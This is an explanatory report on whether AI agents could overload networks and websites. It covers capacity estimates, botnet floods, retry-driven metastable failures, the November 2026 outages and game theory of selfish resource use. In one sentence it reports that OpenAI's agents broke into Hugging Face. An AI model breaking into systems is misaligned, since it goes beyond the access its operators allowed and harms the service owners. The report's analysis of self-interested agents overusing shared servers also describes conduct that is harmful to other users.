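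It would take 1.1 billion agents to fill the world's international links, about two million times the 500 that the shop can serve. Much of that gap comes from comparing a single website with all of those links combined. A single 400-gigabit port is a fairer comparison, and it can carry the pages of 200,000 example agents, 400 times as many as the shop can serve. Techzine's *Dutch internet exchange sets new record* (2026) reports that the number of these ports at the Amsterdam exchange grew by 65% in a year.

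The factor of 400 reflects the different work that routers and web servers do. A router reads the address on each packet of data and passes the packet on, which its hardware does extremely fast. A web server has to build each page from a database, which is far more work even when the page is small. The rest of the gap depends on how agents are spread across sites. A billion agents divided evenly among two million such shops would put 500 on each and fill them all, but real customers crowd onto a few sites. When tickets for a popular concert go on sale, half a million agents might arrive at one site while the links around it stay mostly empty.

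| Resource | Capacity or traffic | Example agents that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest website | 50 pages per second | 500 |
| One 400-gigabit port | 0.4 Tbps | 200,000 |
| Room left at São Paulo's peak | about 135 Tbps | 68 million |
| Room left at DE-CIX's peak | about 210 Tbps | 105 million |
| World traffic, 2025 average | about 2,230 Tbps | 1.1 billion |
| International internet links | 2,259 Tbps | 1.1 billion |

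Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar spread in its threat report for the first half of the year. It estimates that 0.0001 Tbps (100 Mbps) of attack traffic is enough to overwhelm a server or website, 0.1 Tbps is enough to knock most unprotected data centres offline, and 1 Tbps strains even major internet infrastructure. The last figure is 10,000 times the first. These thresholds don't translate directly into numbers of agents, because Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks and attackers choose messages that cause as much work as possible.

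The security company Netscout found that firewalls, which filter requests, and load balancers, which share them out among servers, can run out of resources while the network link still has room (Help Net Security, *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity*, 2026).

### How many copies the chips can run

These sums don't account for whether there are enough chips to run a billion agents. Every copy needs time on a chip, and a large model needs several chips to run at all. Epoch AI's calculation uses Kimi K2.6, an open model made up of a trillion numbers called weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's GB200 system has 72 chips in a rack with 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, so the weights alone fill most of the memory of three chips.

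Further copies on the same chips share those weights. Each needs only its own working memory for what it has read so far, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens or, at the same rate, 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. So although the first copy needs three expensive chips, a second needs only a small part of one.

The number of copies that a rack can serve depends mostly on how much input each copy has to process. Epoch AI used a theoretical model, adjusted to fit 111 real test runs, to estimate the total output of all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 48,000 racks. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. At 35 output tokens per second per copy, one rack can serve about 12,000 copies with 8,000 tokens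 of input, 3,600 with 25,000 and 300 with 128,000.

Epoch AI uses the two longer settings to represent agents because agents carry a long record of their work from turn to turn. On that basis, these chips could run between 14 million and 170 million agents at once. The chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, so all of it together could run perhaps 36 million to 430 million agents.

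The stock has grown since then. In May, Epoch AI projected that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the past year's growth at 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for computing power. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Applying the lower rate to the bottom of the range and the higher rate to the top gives about 120 million to 2 billion agents in late 2026. This also suggests that older chips are worse at running agents than their computing power implies, so the true figure is probably not near the top of the range.

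The chip count is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the figure to January. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count includes chips on delivery, so some were not yet running, and it leaves out gaming cards and laptops. A model with eight billion weights would need only 4 gigabytes of memory and could run on many of those devices, so there could be many more copies of weaker agents.

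At 2 Mbps each, 120 million agents would need 240 Tbps, about a tenth of the world's average traffic. Two billion would need 4,000 Tbps, more than the international links can carry. The supply of chips doesn't rule out filling those links, but even on the most generous estimate it would take more than half of the world's AI chips, and those chips couldn't also be used to train models or answer people's questions. The example agent also loads pages quickly. At 35 tokens per second, Epoch AI's 1,000 tokens of output take 29 seconds. An agent that loads one page in that time uses 0.7 Mbps, and two billion of them would need 1,400 Tbps, which the international links could carry.

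Actual use is far below this. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all providers process about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. With eight input tokens for each output token, that is about 16 million copies writing at any moment, many of them chatbots or search summaries. If all 16 million loaded pages like the example agent, they would need 32 Tbps, slightly more than DE-CIX's record peak. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, so this comparison will soon be out of date.

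### Traffic that needs no chips

The number of copies doesn't limit traffic, because an agent can write a short script and leave it running while it does something else. The script needs neither a model nor an AI chip. A rented server with a one-gigabit connection can load as many pages as 500 of the example agents, and one copy could run scripts on dozens of these servers if its owner paid for them. A single script sending 50 requests per second would use all of the example shop's capacity.

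Denial-of-service attacks show how much traffic ordinary devices can send. An attacker floods a service with traffic to make it unavailable, often from a botnet, a large group of hacked devices. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) describes a 29.7 Tbps flood from Aisuru, a botnet of an estimated one to four million devices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a flood from Aisuru and its relative Kimwolf reached 31.4 Tbps in November 2025 and lasted 35 seconds.

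At its peak, that flood carried as much traffic as 16 million of the example agents would load. The devices sending it were mostly home routers, web cameras and similar equipment. Krebs on Security (2026) puts the combined size of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets at more than three million devices. If three million took part, each sent about 10 Mbps on average, as much as five agents would load.

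Cloudflare reported no larger flood for the first nine months of 2026. The number of floods above 1 Tbps rose from 130 in the first quarter to 805 in the second, then fell to 251 in the third. Cloudflare's third-quarter report (2026) links the fall to police action against the four botnets. That link is doubtful, because the police acted in March and the number rose sixfold in the next quarter.

Cloudflare's systems stopped both record floods automatically. Its network now has a capacity of 500 Tbps, and the larger flood would take up about 6% of that. The internet providers whose customers owned the hacked devices had more trouble. Yoachimik and Pacheco quote Krebs on Security as finding "widespread collateral Internet disruption" in the United States, although the providers were not the targets. SC Media quotes Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the security company Global Secure Layer, as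 saying that 0.5 Tbps had come through Comcast's network alone, and that so much traffic leaving one region would slow other services. It would take no more than 250,000 example agents to load as much data as came through Comcast. But agents mostly receive data, and home networks usually have much more capacity for receiving than for sending, so agents would probably cause less trouble there than the same volume of outgoing attack traffic.

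The floods are weaker evidence of how networks would handle a continuous load. Networks have survived 30 Tbps for half a minute, but agents working for users would send traffic all day. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare blocked 272.6 petabytes of network-level attack traffic, which averages only 0.27 Tbps over the three months.

Floods of requests are closer to what agents do. Cloudflare blocked 14.4 trillion attack requests for web content in that quarter, or 1.8 million per second. The example agent sends one page request every ten seconds, so matching that rate would take 18 million agents. During a campaign in December 2025, the largest floods averaged 54 million requests per second, which would take 540 million agents.

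But blocking a request is much easier than answering it. In the third quarter of 2025, nearly 70% of request floods came from botnets that Cloudflare already knew, so it could discard them. Another 20% or so came from fake browsers or browsers running without a screen, or had other suspicious features. Agents that work for paying customers often use browsers without a screen too. A shop loses sales if it discards their requests, but to answer them it has to build every page.

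### Video and direct data interfaces

The results for links change greatly if agents do something other than load web pages. The table uses the same 2,259 Tbps of international capacity and the same site, which can answer 50 requests per second. The 5-kilobyte reply and the download speed are assumptions.

| What the agent does | Bandwidth | Agents that fill the international links | Agents that fill the site |
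|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a 5-kilobyte data reply every second | 0.04 Mbps | 56 billion | 50 |
| Fetches only a page's HTML every ten seconds | 0.13 Mbps | 18 billion | 500 |
| Loads a full page every ten seconds | 2 Mbps | 1.1 billion | 500 |
| Streams a film at normal speed | 3.3 Mbps | 680 million | – |
| Downloads films one after another | 100 Mbps | 23 million | – |

A plausible number of agents could strain long-distance links only by downloading video. A person takes two hours to watch a film, but software can download it in four minutes at 100 Mbps and start on the next. The chips could easily run 23 million such agents, and a script that only stores the files doesn't need those chips. The model would have to process any video it used, though, and few tasks call for that much. Crawlers that collect training material have a stronger reason to download video, as Wikimedia found. The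 first link to fill would usually be the home connection, because a single agent downloading at this rate would use all of a family's 100 Mbps line.

With a direct data interface (API), the agent gets only the price or seat number it asked for. The reply in the table is 500 times smaller than a full page, so the network links no longer limit how many agents can be served. The server still has to look up each answer, but it doesn't have to lay out a page, so it may manage more than 50 replies per second. However, short replies also take the model little computation to read, so agents can ask more often. If each agent sends one request per second, 50 agents fill a site that handles 50 requests per second, while the same site could have served 500 agents loading pages. A shop can avoid most of this load by publishing its whole price list as one file. The database then looks up the prices once,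 and a delivery network can hand out copies to as many agents as ask.

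## How excess demand turns into an outage

The modest shop's website can serve 500 of the example agents, but its visitors would notice delays before all 500 arrived. Requests arrive unevenly, so even a server with spare capacity sometimes receives several at once, and some have to wait. Near full capacity, the server has very little free time to clear the backlog, so delays grow steeply.

### Delay near full capacity

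Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this. It assumes one server, requests that arrive randomly and independently, and random response preparation times.

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The time in the system includes both the wait and the service. The service rate is the server's capacity C, and the formula holds only while the arrival rate is below C.

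Delays grow steeply as a server nears its capacity. A server that can complete 1,000 requests per second takes an average of 2 milliseconds per request when 500 arrive per second, 10 milliseconds when 900 arrive, and 100 milliseconds when 990 arrive. At the shop, a page would take an average of 0.2 seconds with 450 agents and 2 seconds with 495. Real services have many servers and more irregular traffic, so the exact numbers differ. As load rises, a large pool of servers stays fast for longer but then slows more abruptly, which gives its operators less warning.

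Above capacity, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing, as it did in the café. If 1,100 requests arrive per second for ten minutes and arrivals then fall back to 900, the backlog takes another ten minutes to clear. This kind of overload ends by itself, but the formula doesn't account for people and programs repeating their requests when an answer is late.

### Retries and metastable failure

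Suppose the server that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 900 new ones per second. If a client (the program that sends a request) gets no answer within two seconds, it tries again, up to four tries in all. The server takes requests in the order they arrived. On a normal day, no client needs a second try.

If a fault stops the server for one second, 900 requests pile up. The server still answers each of them within a second of its arrival, before any client has given up. It clears the backlog in nine seconds because it can complete 100 more requests per second than arrive.

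If the fault lasts five seconds, clients start retrying while the server is still down, and 8,100 requests are waiting when it returns, which take 8.1 seconds to process. By the time the server reaches any of them, the client has stopped waiting. New requests join the back of the queue and are also answered too late. Soon every client is using all four tries, and the server receives 3,600 requests per second. Availability is zero, even though the fault is over and the server is running at full capacity.

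With the same capacity and the same clients, the server recovers in about a minute or less if it keeps only a short queue and immediately rejects everything else, which takes much less work than answering. It then answers the requests it accepts in time, completing close to 1,000 per second. Only 900 new requests arrive per second, so the number of clients still trying falls.

Engineers call the first outcome a metastable failure, an outage that continues after its trigger has gone because the system's own reactions keep it overloaded. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the framework, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) distinguishes these failures from ordinary overload by throughput, the work a system completes per second. Throughput recovers from an ordinary overload when the shock ends,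 but stays low in a metastable failure.

The system can escape this state only if demand falls far below the level it could handle before. The example server can run at 900 new requests per second indefinitely. Once it is stuck and every client is trying four times, new requests have to fall below 250 per second before it can catch up. Operators may therefore have to turn most customers away for a while to serve any of them.

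*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives another example, in which a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000 but the server remains overloaded. Huang and colleagues also searched public incident reports from organisations of all sizes. They classed four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade as metastable, but that share is only a rough guide because companies choose what to publish. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the work by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and health-care researchers, among others, already knew such problems well.

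Losing stored copies of pages can also keep a site overloaded, even without retries. If a content delivery network normally answers nine in ten requests from its copies and then loses them, the site's own server receives ten times its usual load. If the server is then too slow to deliver pages, the network cannot replace its copies, and the load stays at that level.

Tests often miss these failures because there are too many combinations of settings, load and timing to try them all. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models and simulations to find the dangerous combinations first.

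### The congestion collapse of 1986

The early internet had the same problem on its links. Computers send data in small packets, and the sender transmits a packet again if the receiver doesn't acknowledge it in time. When a queue delays a packet, the sender may send a second copy while the first is still waiting. Enough duplicates will fill the link and cause congestion collapse, in which the network is busy but delivers little useful data.

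In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) describes the repair, which changed the senders' software and left the links as they were. A sender starts slowly and speeds up as acknowledgements return. It measures how much the travel time varies, to avoid treating a slow packet as lost, and waits longer after each failed attempt. When a packet is lost, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion, halves the amount of data it has in transit, and then increases it gradually.

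Most internet traffic still follows congestion-control rules descended from these. They protect links well against large transfers by ordinary software, which is one reason a billion page-loading agents would be more likely to slow the network than to make it collapse. But they apply to each connection separately, so a program that opens ten connections gets roughly ten shares of a crowded link. They also rely on senders to follow them, which an attacker can refuse to do.

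Network congestion control does very little to protect servers from overload. A request for a shop's search page fits into a single packet, so it arrives before congestion control can slow it down. Congestion control also doesn't measure how much work the request creates for the database. When a client gives up and tries again on a new connection, the network treats the retry as new traffic. The links to a shop can therefore stay uncongested while its server is stuck in a metastable failure.

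### What agents might change

Since retries matter so much, the effect of AI agents depends partly on what they do after an error. Direct measurements are scarce, but server-error tests by Chen and colleagues give some indication. Suppose the example server is failing every request and agents have 900 questions per second for it. At the rates measured in the tests, software like Anthropic's, which didn't retry, would send 900 requests per second, while software like OpenAI's, which did, would send between 2,700 and 7,200. The server could recover under the first load but not the second. The tests don't show what the same software would do in a long outage, or how often a model would call the tool again after the software stopped retrying.

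The rest is inference from how agents work. People give up when a website fails, at least for a while, but an agent with an unfinished task may keep trying, and its retries can multiply. If a supervising agent runs the task four times, the model calls the fetching software four times in each run, and the software tries four times per call, one instruction produces 64 requests. But an agent can also read an error message with instructions to retry in ten minutes, and wait if its developer has given it a way to. Each further call to the model costs the owner money, which should discourage endless retrying, though this doesn't limit a script that the agent leaves running.

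Agents may also switch to another service faster than people do. Suppose three equal services each run at 70% of capacity and one fails. If all its users move to the other two, each of those has to handle 105% of its capacity, and they fail as well. An agent could move within seconds, whereas many people don't bother to open an account elsewhere and some wait.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but agents that run on the same schedule or wait the same time before retrying would send them together. The 900 requests per second in the example add up to 54,000 per minute. If they all arrived at the start of each minute, the server would need 54 seconds to answer them, and nearly all would miss a two-second deadline even though average demand was below capacity. Ordinary scheduled programs already cause such bursts, which developers can avoid by adding a random delay.

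Many agent tasks are also long chains in which each call depends on the one before. If a task takes 50 calls and each succeeds 99% of the time, only about 61% of tasks finish without an error. An agent that restarted the task after every error would make 65 calls on average to finish it. If the success rate fell to 95%, it would make 240, so a small decline in availability would nearly quadruple the load on a service that was already overloaded. Agents that save their progress avoid most of this, but it is unclear how many do.

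### The outages of November 2026

Many people blamed AI agents for disruptions at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines from 12 to 16 November 2026. Microsoft's disruption is the best documented. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the company said the impact lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a software defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. A code change in July introduced the defect, which made parts of the software wait for one another, especially on servers with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests used machines with fewer cores and missed it. On 12 November, about 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved onto the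 same servers, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and maintains that it would have been harmless without the defect.

Microsoft's systems then spread the failure by automatically redirecting users from failed servers to healthy ones, executive vice president Charles Lamanna explained in a post reported in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. Redirecting users normally keeps the service running, but this time the extra traffic triggered the same defect on the healthy servers, until more than 80% of all servers had stopped responding. Safeguards that should have contained the failure within one part of the gateway did not work.

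Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) reports measurements from outside Microsoft, using traffic data from many broadband providers. Half of the 32 locations that went offline had lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes. Responses from Exchange Online fell about 73% below their expected level, while connection attempts rose as much as 68% above theirs because Outlook programs and phones kept retrying. When servers came back, the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again.

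The outage only partly fits the definition of a metastable failure, which is what Infoblox calls it. The defect was still on the servers when they failed again, so the outage doesn't show that retries alone would have kept them down. Most locations stayed down overnight even though attempts eased. They recovered as engineers removed the defect, even though attempts jumped again when waiting clients reconnected. Retries made recovery harder, but the defect probably mattered more.

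Retrying also did some good. Mail servers hold a message they can't deliver and try again later. Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

Agents probably did not supply the extra load. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) reports that Microsoft first suspected a rise in demand, but later said that demand had not surged and that some servers had dropped out, leaving the rest to carry their load. Infoblox's data can't settle the question independently, because broadband providers see traffic from homes and offices, while many agents run in data centres. Microsoft also said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).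 The company sells AI agents and has an interest in saying so, but its explanation names a particular code change, and service returned when engineers reversed that change. The evidence for this explanation is much better than the evidence that agents were responsible. The outage did affect agents, since it hit the connectors through which OpenAI's and Anthropic's services reach Microsoft's.

The wider internet worked normally during the Microsoft outage. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, by Luke Kehoe, reports that delays between users and the major delivery networks did not change during the worst of it. Kehoe works for Ookla, which measures connection speeds and owns Downdetector.

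Too much traffic caused the failure at the FAA, but it came from the agency's own equipment. The contractor L3Harris was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 13 November. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had gone ahead without knowing the main fibre-optic line was defective, and that this sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The transportation secretary has asked for an independent investigation, so the details may change.

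MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network stabilized after L3Harris cut off the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the FAA disabled a broadcasting function on the routers where the traffic originated. This looks like an ordinary overload, which ends when the source of the excess traffic is removed.

The public explanations for the other two disruptions are much less detailed. United, which briefly delayed departures on 16 November, cited a technology problem, Walker reports. JPMorgan Chase attributed its disruption to a software bug. Neither explanation mentions excess demand, though United's is too vague to rule it out.

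Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, supported the suspicion of AI. He told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry believed "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). But he also called the incidents unrelated and was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks. The idea seemed more believable after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, although OpenAI maintains that the break-in did not affect service availability.

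Experts Walker interviewed doubted that the outages had a common cause. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, attributed the suspicion to people's habit of seeing patterns in coincidences. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb described the outages as cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and rejected the idea that code written with AI was to blame. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, was more worried about the pressure to run complex systems faster and more cheaply, with fewer tests and safeguards.

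Microsoft's outage accounts for most of the record week on Downdetector, so the week's total is not good evidence of a wider breakdown. Users in the United States sent nearly 6 million problem reports in the seven days to 16 November. About 3.9 million of these, roughly two-thirds, concerned Microsoft's services and came within 60 hours of the start of its outage. Users can also report the wrong company. Complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, and Kehoe thinks this was probably because emails to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed their own provider.

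## Why self-interested agents overuse a shared resource

When users together ask for more than a server can handle, all of them get worse service. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows why agents often won't hold back even if they understand this. An agent gets the whole benefit of its extra request, while the delay it causes falls mostly on others.

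Flat pricing makes overuse worse. *Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second Price Auction* points out that a user who has paid a fixed fee for an internet connection gets all the benefit of using it more, but shares the benefit of using it less with everyone.

### Sharing a link

The textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*, edited by Nisan and colleagues, has a simple model of overuse, which the lecture slides *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory* present as a bandwidth-sharing game. In the game, n players share one link with a capacity of 1. Each player chooses a share x of the link and earns x times the fraction that nobody uses, so a large share is worth little on a crowded link. If the shares add up to 1 or more, the link fails and everyone gets nothing.

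Suppose the other players together use t. A player that takes x leaves 1 − t − x unused and earns

x(1 − t − x)

The two factors, x and 1 − t − x, add up to 1 − t whatever x is. A product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal (5 × 5 is more than 4 × 6), so the player does best by taking x = (1 − t)/2, which is half of what the others leave.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In this game's equilibrium, each player's share equals the unused part of the link, so the n shares and the unused part divide the link into n + 1 equal pieces. Each player takes 1/(n + 1) of the link and earns 1/(n + 1)², and together they earn n/(n + 1)².

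The players could earn more. If their total use is T, their combined payoff is T(1 − T), which is largest when T is 1/2. The highest possible combined payoff is therefore 1/4, which they reach if each player uses 1/(2n).

| Players | Link in use at equilibrium | Total value | Part of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.22 | 89% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.083 | 33% |
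| 100 | 99% | 0.0098 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.4% |

With ten players, the best arrangement gives each of them 5% of the link and a value of 0.025. But any nine of them leave 55% of the link free, so if the tenth takes half of that, 27.5%, its value triples to 0.076. The value for each of the others falls to 0.014. The tenth player gains 0.051, and the other nine together lose twice that. Every player has the same incentive to take more, and if they all act on it, each ends up with 0.008.

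*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter of lecture notes, finds other equilibria in which everyone gets nothing. If ten players each try to use a ninth of the link's capacity, the link fails, and no player can restore it alone because the other nine still use all of its capacity.

The problem is less severe on most of the internet than in the model. In the model, each unit of traffic on a half-used link is worth only half as much as on an empty one. But by the queueing formula, a server that can complete 1,000 requests per second takes 2 milliseconds per request at half capacity, compared with 1 when almost idle, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

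The players also want as much of the link as they can profitably get, whereas most agents need a limited amount. The example agent that loads one page every ten seconds uses 2 Mbps and has no use for more. A 400-gigabit port can serve 200,000 of these agents, so 100,000 would use half of it. In the game, restraint benefits nobody until agents use more than half of the link's capacity. Overuse by agents with limited needs therefore depends on the capacity-to-population ratio C/N, the number of agents a resource can serve at once divided by the number that compete for it. In this game, these agents cause no overuse while C/N is at least 2. The port has a ratio of 2 with 100,000 agents, but a shop that can serve 500 agents and has 5,000 competing for it has a ratio of 0.1.

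Some players do want nearly unlimited use of the resource, as the bettors behind the bots on The-Numbers.com probably did. The game also leaves out other people who use the same link. Overuse harms them too, so the total harm can be greater than the table shows.

### Who counts as a player

Each player in this game is a separate interest, which can run many copies of an agent. If 1,000 copies work for one company that cares only about their combined results, n is 1, and the copies together take half the link and get all of the possible value. If they serve 1,000 different users and each looks after its own user, n is 1,000 and they get only 0.4% of the possible value. If ten companies run 100 copies each, n is 10 and they get a third.

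If a company tells each of 1,000 copies of an AI agent to finish its own task as fast as possible, and nothing makes the copies take account of one another, they behave as 1,000 separate players even though they have one owner.

Conversely, many users' agents can form a single player. Chen and colleagues found in their tests of AI search services that a vendor's software controls how often to retry a failed request and whether to reuse a page for the next customer. A vendor that wants its service to run well for all its customers has some reason to limit their combined load. On many websites the players may therefore be a handful of vendors, which would make n much smaller than the number of copies.

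But an owner can gain by splitting its copies into rival groups. With ten owners acting as one player each, every owner earns 1/121, or 0.0083. If one owner splits its copies into two competing players, there are 11 players earning 1/144 each, and that owner earns 0.0139 in total. This is two-thirds more than before, because the other nine owners use less of the link as it becomes more crowded. If all ten owners split their copies this way, there are 20 players and each owner earns 0.0045, little more than half the original amount. An owner gains from splitting only if the others notice the crowding and cut back, which most agents today are unlikely to do.

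### Choosing a route

Agents also choose where to send requests they would make anyway, for example by picking one of several servers. *Worst-case Equilibria*, by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, analyzes how much performance a network loses when its users make such choices selfishly. Researchers now call the measure of this loss the price of anarchy. For delays, it is the total delay at equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total delay.

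*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives an example in which traffic can take either of two links. The first always takes 1 second. The delay on the second, in seconds, equals the fraction of the traffic that uses it. The second link is never slower than the first, so selfish users all take it and wait 1 second. If they split evenly, half would wait 1 second and half would wait 0.5 seconds, for an average of 0.75 seconds. The price of anarchy, which is the average wait under selfish routing divided by the lowest possible average, is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

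Selfish users overuse the second link because each considers only its own delay there, x, and ignores the delay it adds for users already on the link, which totals another x. The sum, 2x, equals the other link's 1-second delay when half the traffic is on each link.

Roughgarden and Tardos prove that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio of total delay under selfish routing to total delay under the best routing in any network where delay on every link is linear, meaning a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the traffic. Their proof adds the traffic in two halves. The best way to route the first half is to send half of the equilibrium traffic along each of its usual routes, which produces at least a quarter of the equilibrium's total delay. At that level of traffic, sending one more unit increases total delay by the same amount that each user experiences at equilibrium. Adding the second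 half therefore increases total delay by at least half of the equilibrium's total. The best routing thus produces at least three-quarters as much total delay as selfish routing.

This limit also applies to Braess's paradox, in which adding a link slows everyone down. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version, each trip takes 1.5 units of time before the network gains a shortcut with no delay. Every user then takes the shortcut, which crowds them onto the same two links. Each trip now takes 2 units, again 4/3 of the best possible time.

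Delays at a nearly full server rise much faster than its load. Suppose 990 requests arrive per second, and each can go either to a server with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second or to a slower service that always takes 100 milliseconds. If all of them go to the fast server, each also takes 100 milliseconds, so no agent gains by switching. But if 90 went to the slow service, the other 900 would take only 10 milliseconds each, and the average would be about 18 milliseconds. Selfish choice therefore makes the average delay 5.5 times as long as necessary. As the load gets closer to full capacity, this ratio can grow without limit.

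When delay rises steeply with traffic, Roughgarden and Tardos prove a weaker guarantee: selfish routing never causes more total delay than the best routing of twice as much traffic. The guarantee holds when each user controls a negligible part of the traffic. It can fail when a few large senders must each choose a single route for everything they send. Their counterexample uses delays like those of a queue. An AI company that sends all its customers' requests to one cloud region might be such a sender.

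These results assume a fixed amount of traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos state the 4/3 bound on the condition that all traffic must travel, so selfish users can do harm only by choosing poor routes. In the bandwidth-sharing game, players also choose how much to send, and there is no comparable limit on the harm. The best total value is about 25 times the equilibrium value with 100 players and 250 times with 1,000, even though the value of the link falls only linearly as it fills. Selfish agents can therefore do the most damage through the amount of traffic they choose to send, for example by checking 5,000 shops instead of five. Picking the busier of two mirror sites does limited harm while both have room to spare.

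The routing model describes how agents choose a server or provider better than it describes the path their packets take across the internet, because agents don't choose that path. The companies that run the networks choose it, and they don't always act for the common good. In an example from *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, each of two providers pays only for traffic inside its own network, so it hands packets to the other as soon as it can, even when this makes the whole route worse.

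On network links, restraint depends on senders following the rules of congestion control. Nadav, in a thesis on selfish users of communication protocols, writes that TCP, the most common set of these rules, is surprisingly simple to manipulate for one's own gain. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella et al., 2002) analysed what would happen if every sender adjusted its congestion control to get the highest data rate it could. With an older version of TCP that recovered slowly from lost packets, aggressive senders hurt themselves and the equilibrium was reasonably efficient. With newer versions that recovered quickly, it was very inefficient.

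Congestion-control software has changed a lot since then, so the figures no longer describe today's links. But the work suggests that the internet's stability depends partly on senders not bothering to cheat. Operators can also change senders' incentives, either by charging for use or by changing the order in which a switch serves its users. *Making Greed Work in Networks* examines the second approach.

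### Deciding whether to try

Sometimes an agent can't take a smaller share of a resource and can only decide whether to use it at all. The economist W. Brian Arthur described this problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 do. Any forecast that everyone believes will be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet evening and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

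*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) applies this to AI agents. In each round, each of N agents decides whether to request one unit of a resource that can supply C units. The baseline agents each request a unit at random with probability C/N, so average demand equals capacity.

With three agents and room for one, each tries with probability 1/3:

- nobody tries: (2/3)³ = 8/27
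- exactly one tries: 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27
- two or three try: 1 − 8/27 − 12/27 = 7/27, or 25.9%

The resource is overloaded in about a quarter of rounds and idle in 30% of them, although average demand is exactly right.

Self-interested agents would try more often than this. Under Mori and Johnson's scoring, an agent wins if it tries when there is room or stays away when there isn't. If the other two each try with probability p, trying wins with probability (1 − p)², when neither of them tries, and staying away wins with probability p², when both do. The two options are equally good when p = 1/2, so it is an equilibrium for all three agents to try with probability 1/2, and the overload rate rises to 50%. The scoring is artificial, though, because an agent that stays away from a crowded ticket sale still gets no ticket.

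*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* gives a version with more natural rewards. Staying away earns 0.1. With m users, each user earns 1.1 − 0.1m, so a single user earns 1, nine earn 0.2 each and ten earn 0.1 each. If there are at least ten players, they keep joining until nine use the resource, and a tenth may join too because it earns 0.1 either way. The group does best with five users, who gain 2.5 in total compared with everyone staying away. Nine gain 0.9 and ten gain nothing, so free entry can use up the whole benefit of a resource even when the resource keeps working.

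### The cost of thinking alike

Random choices are much less likely to overload a resource when the group is large, because the variation in individual choices mostly cancels out. Suppose each of N = 1,000 agents independently tries to use a resource with probability p = 0.4, and the resource can serve 450. Demand averages Np = 400, with a variance of Np(1 − p) = 240 and a standard deviation of about 15.5. Capacity is more than three standard deviations above average demand, so overload occurs in only about 0.06% of rounds.

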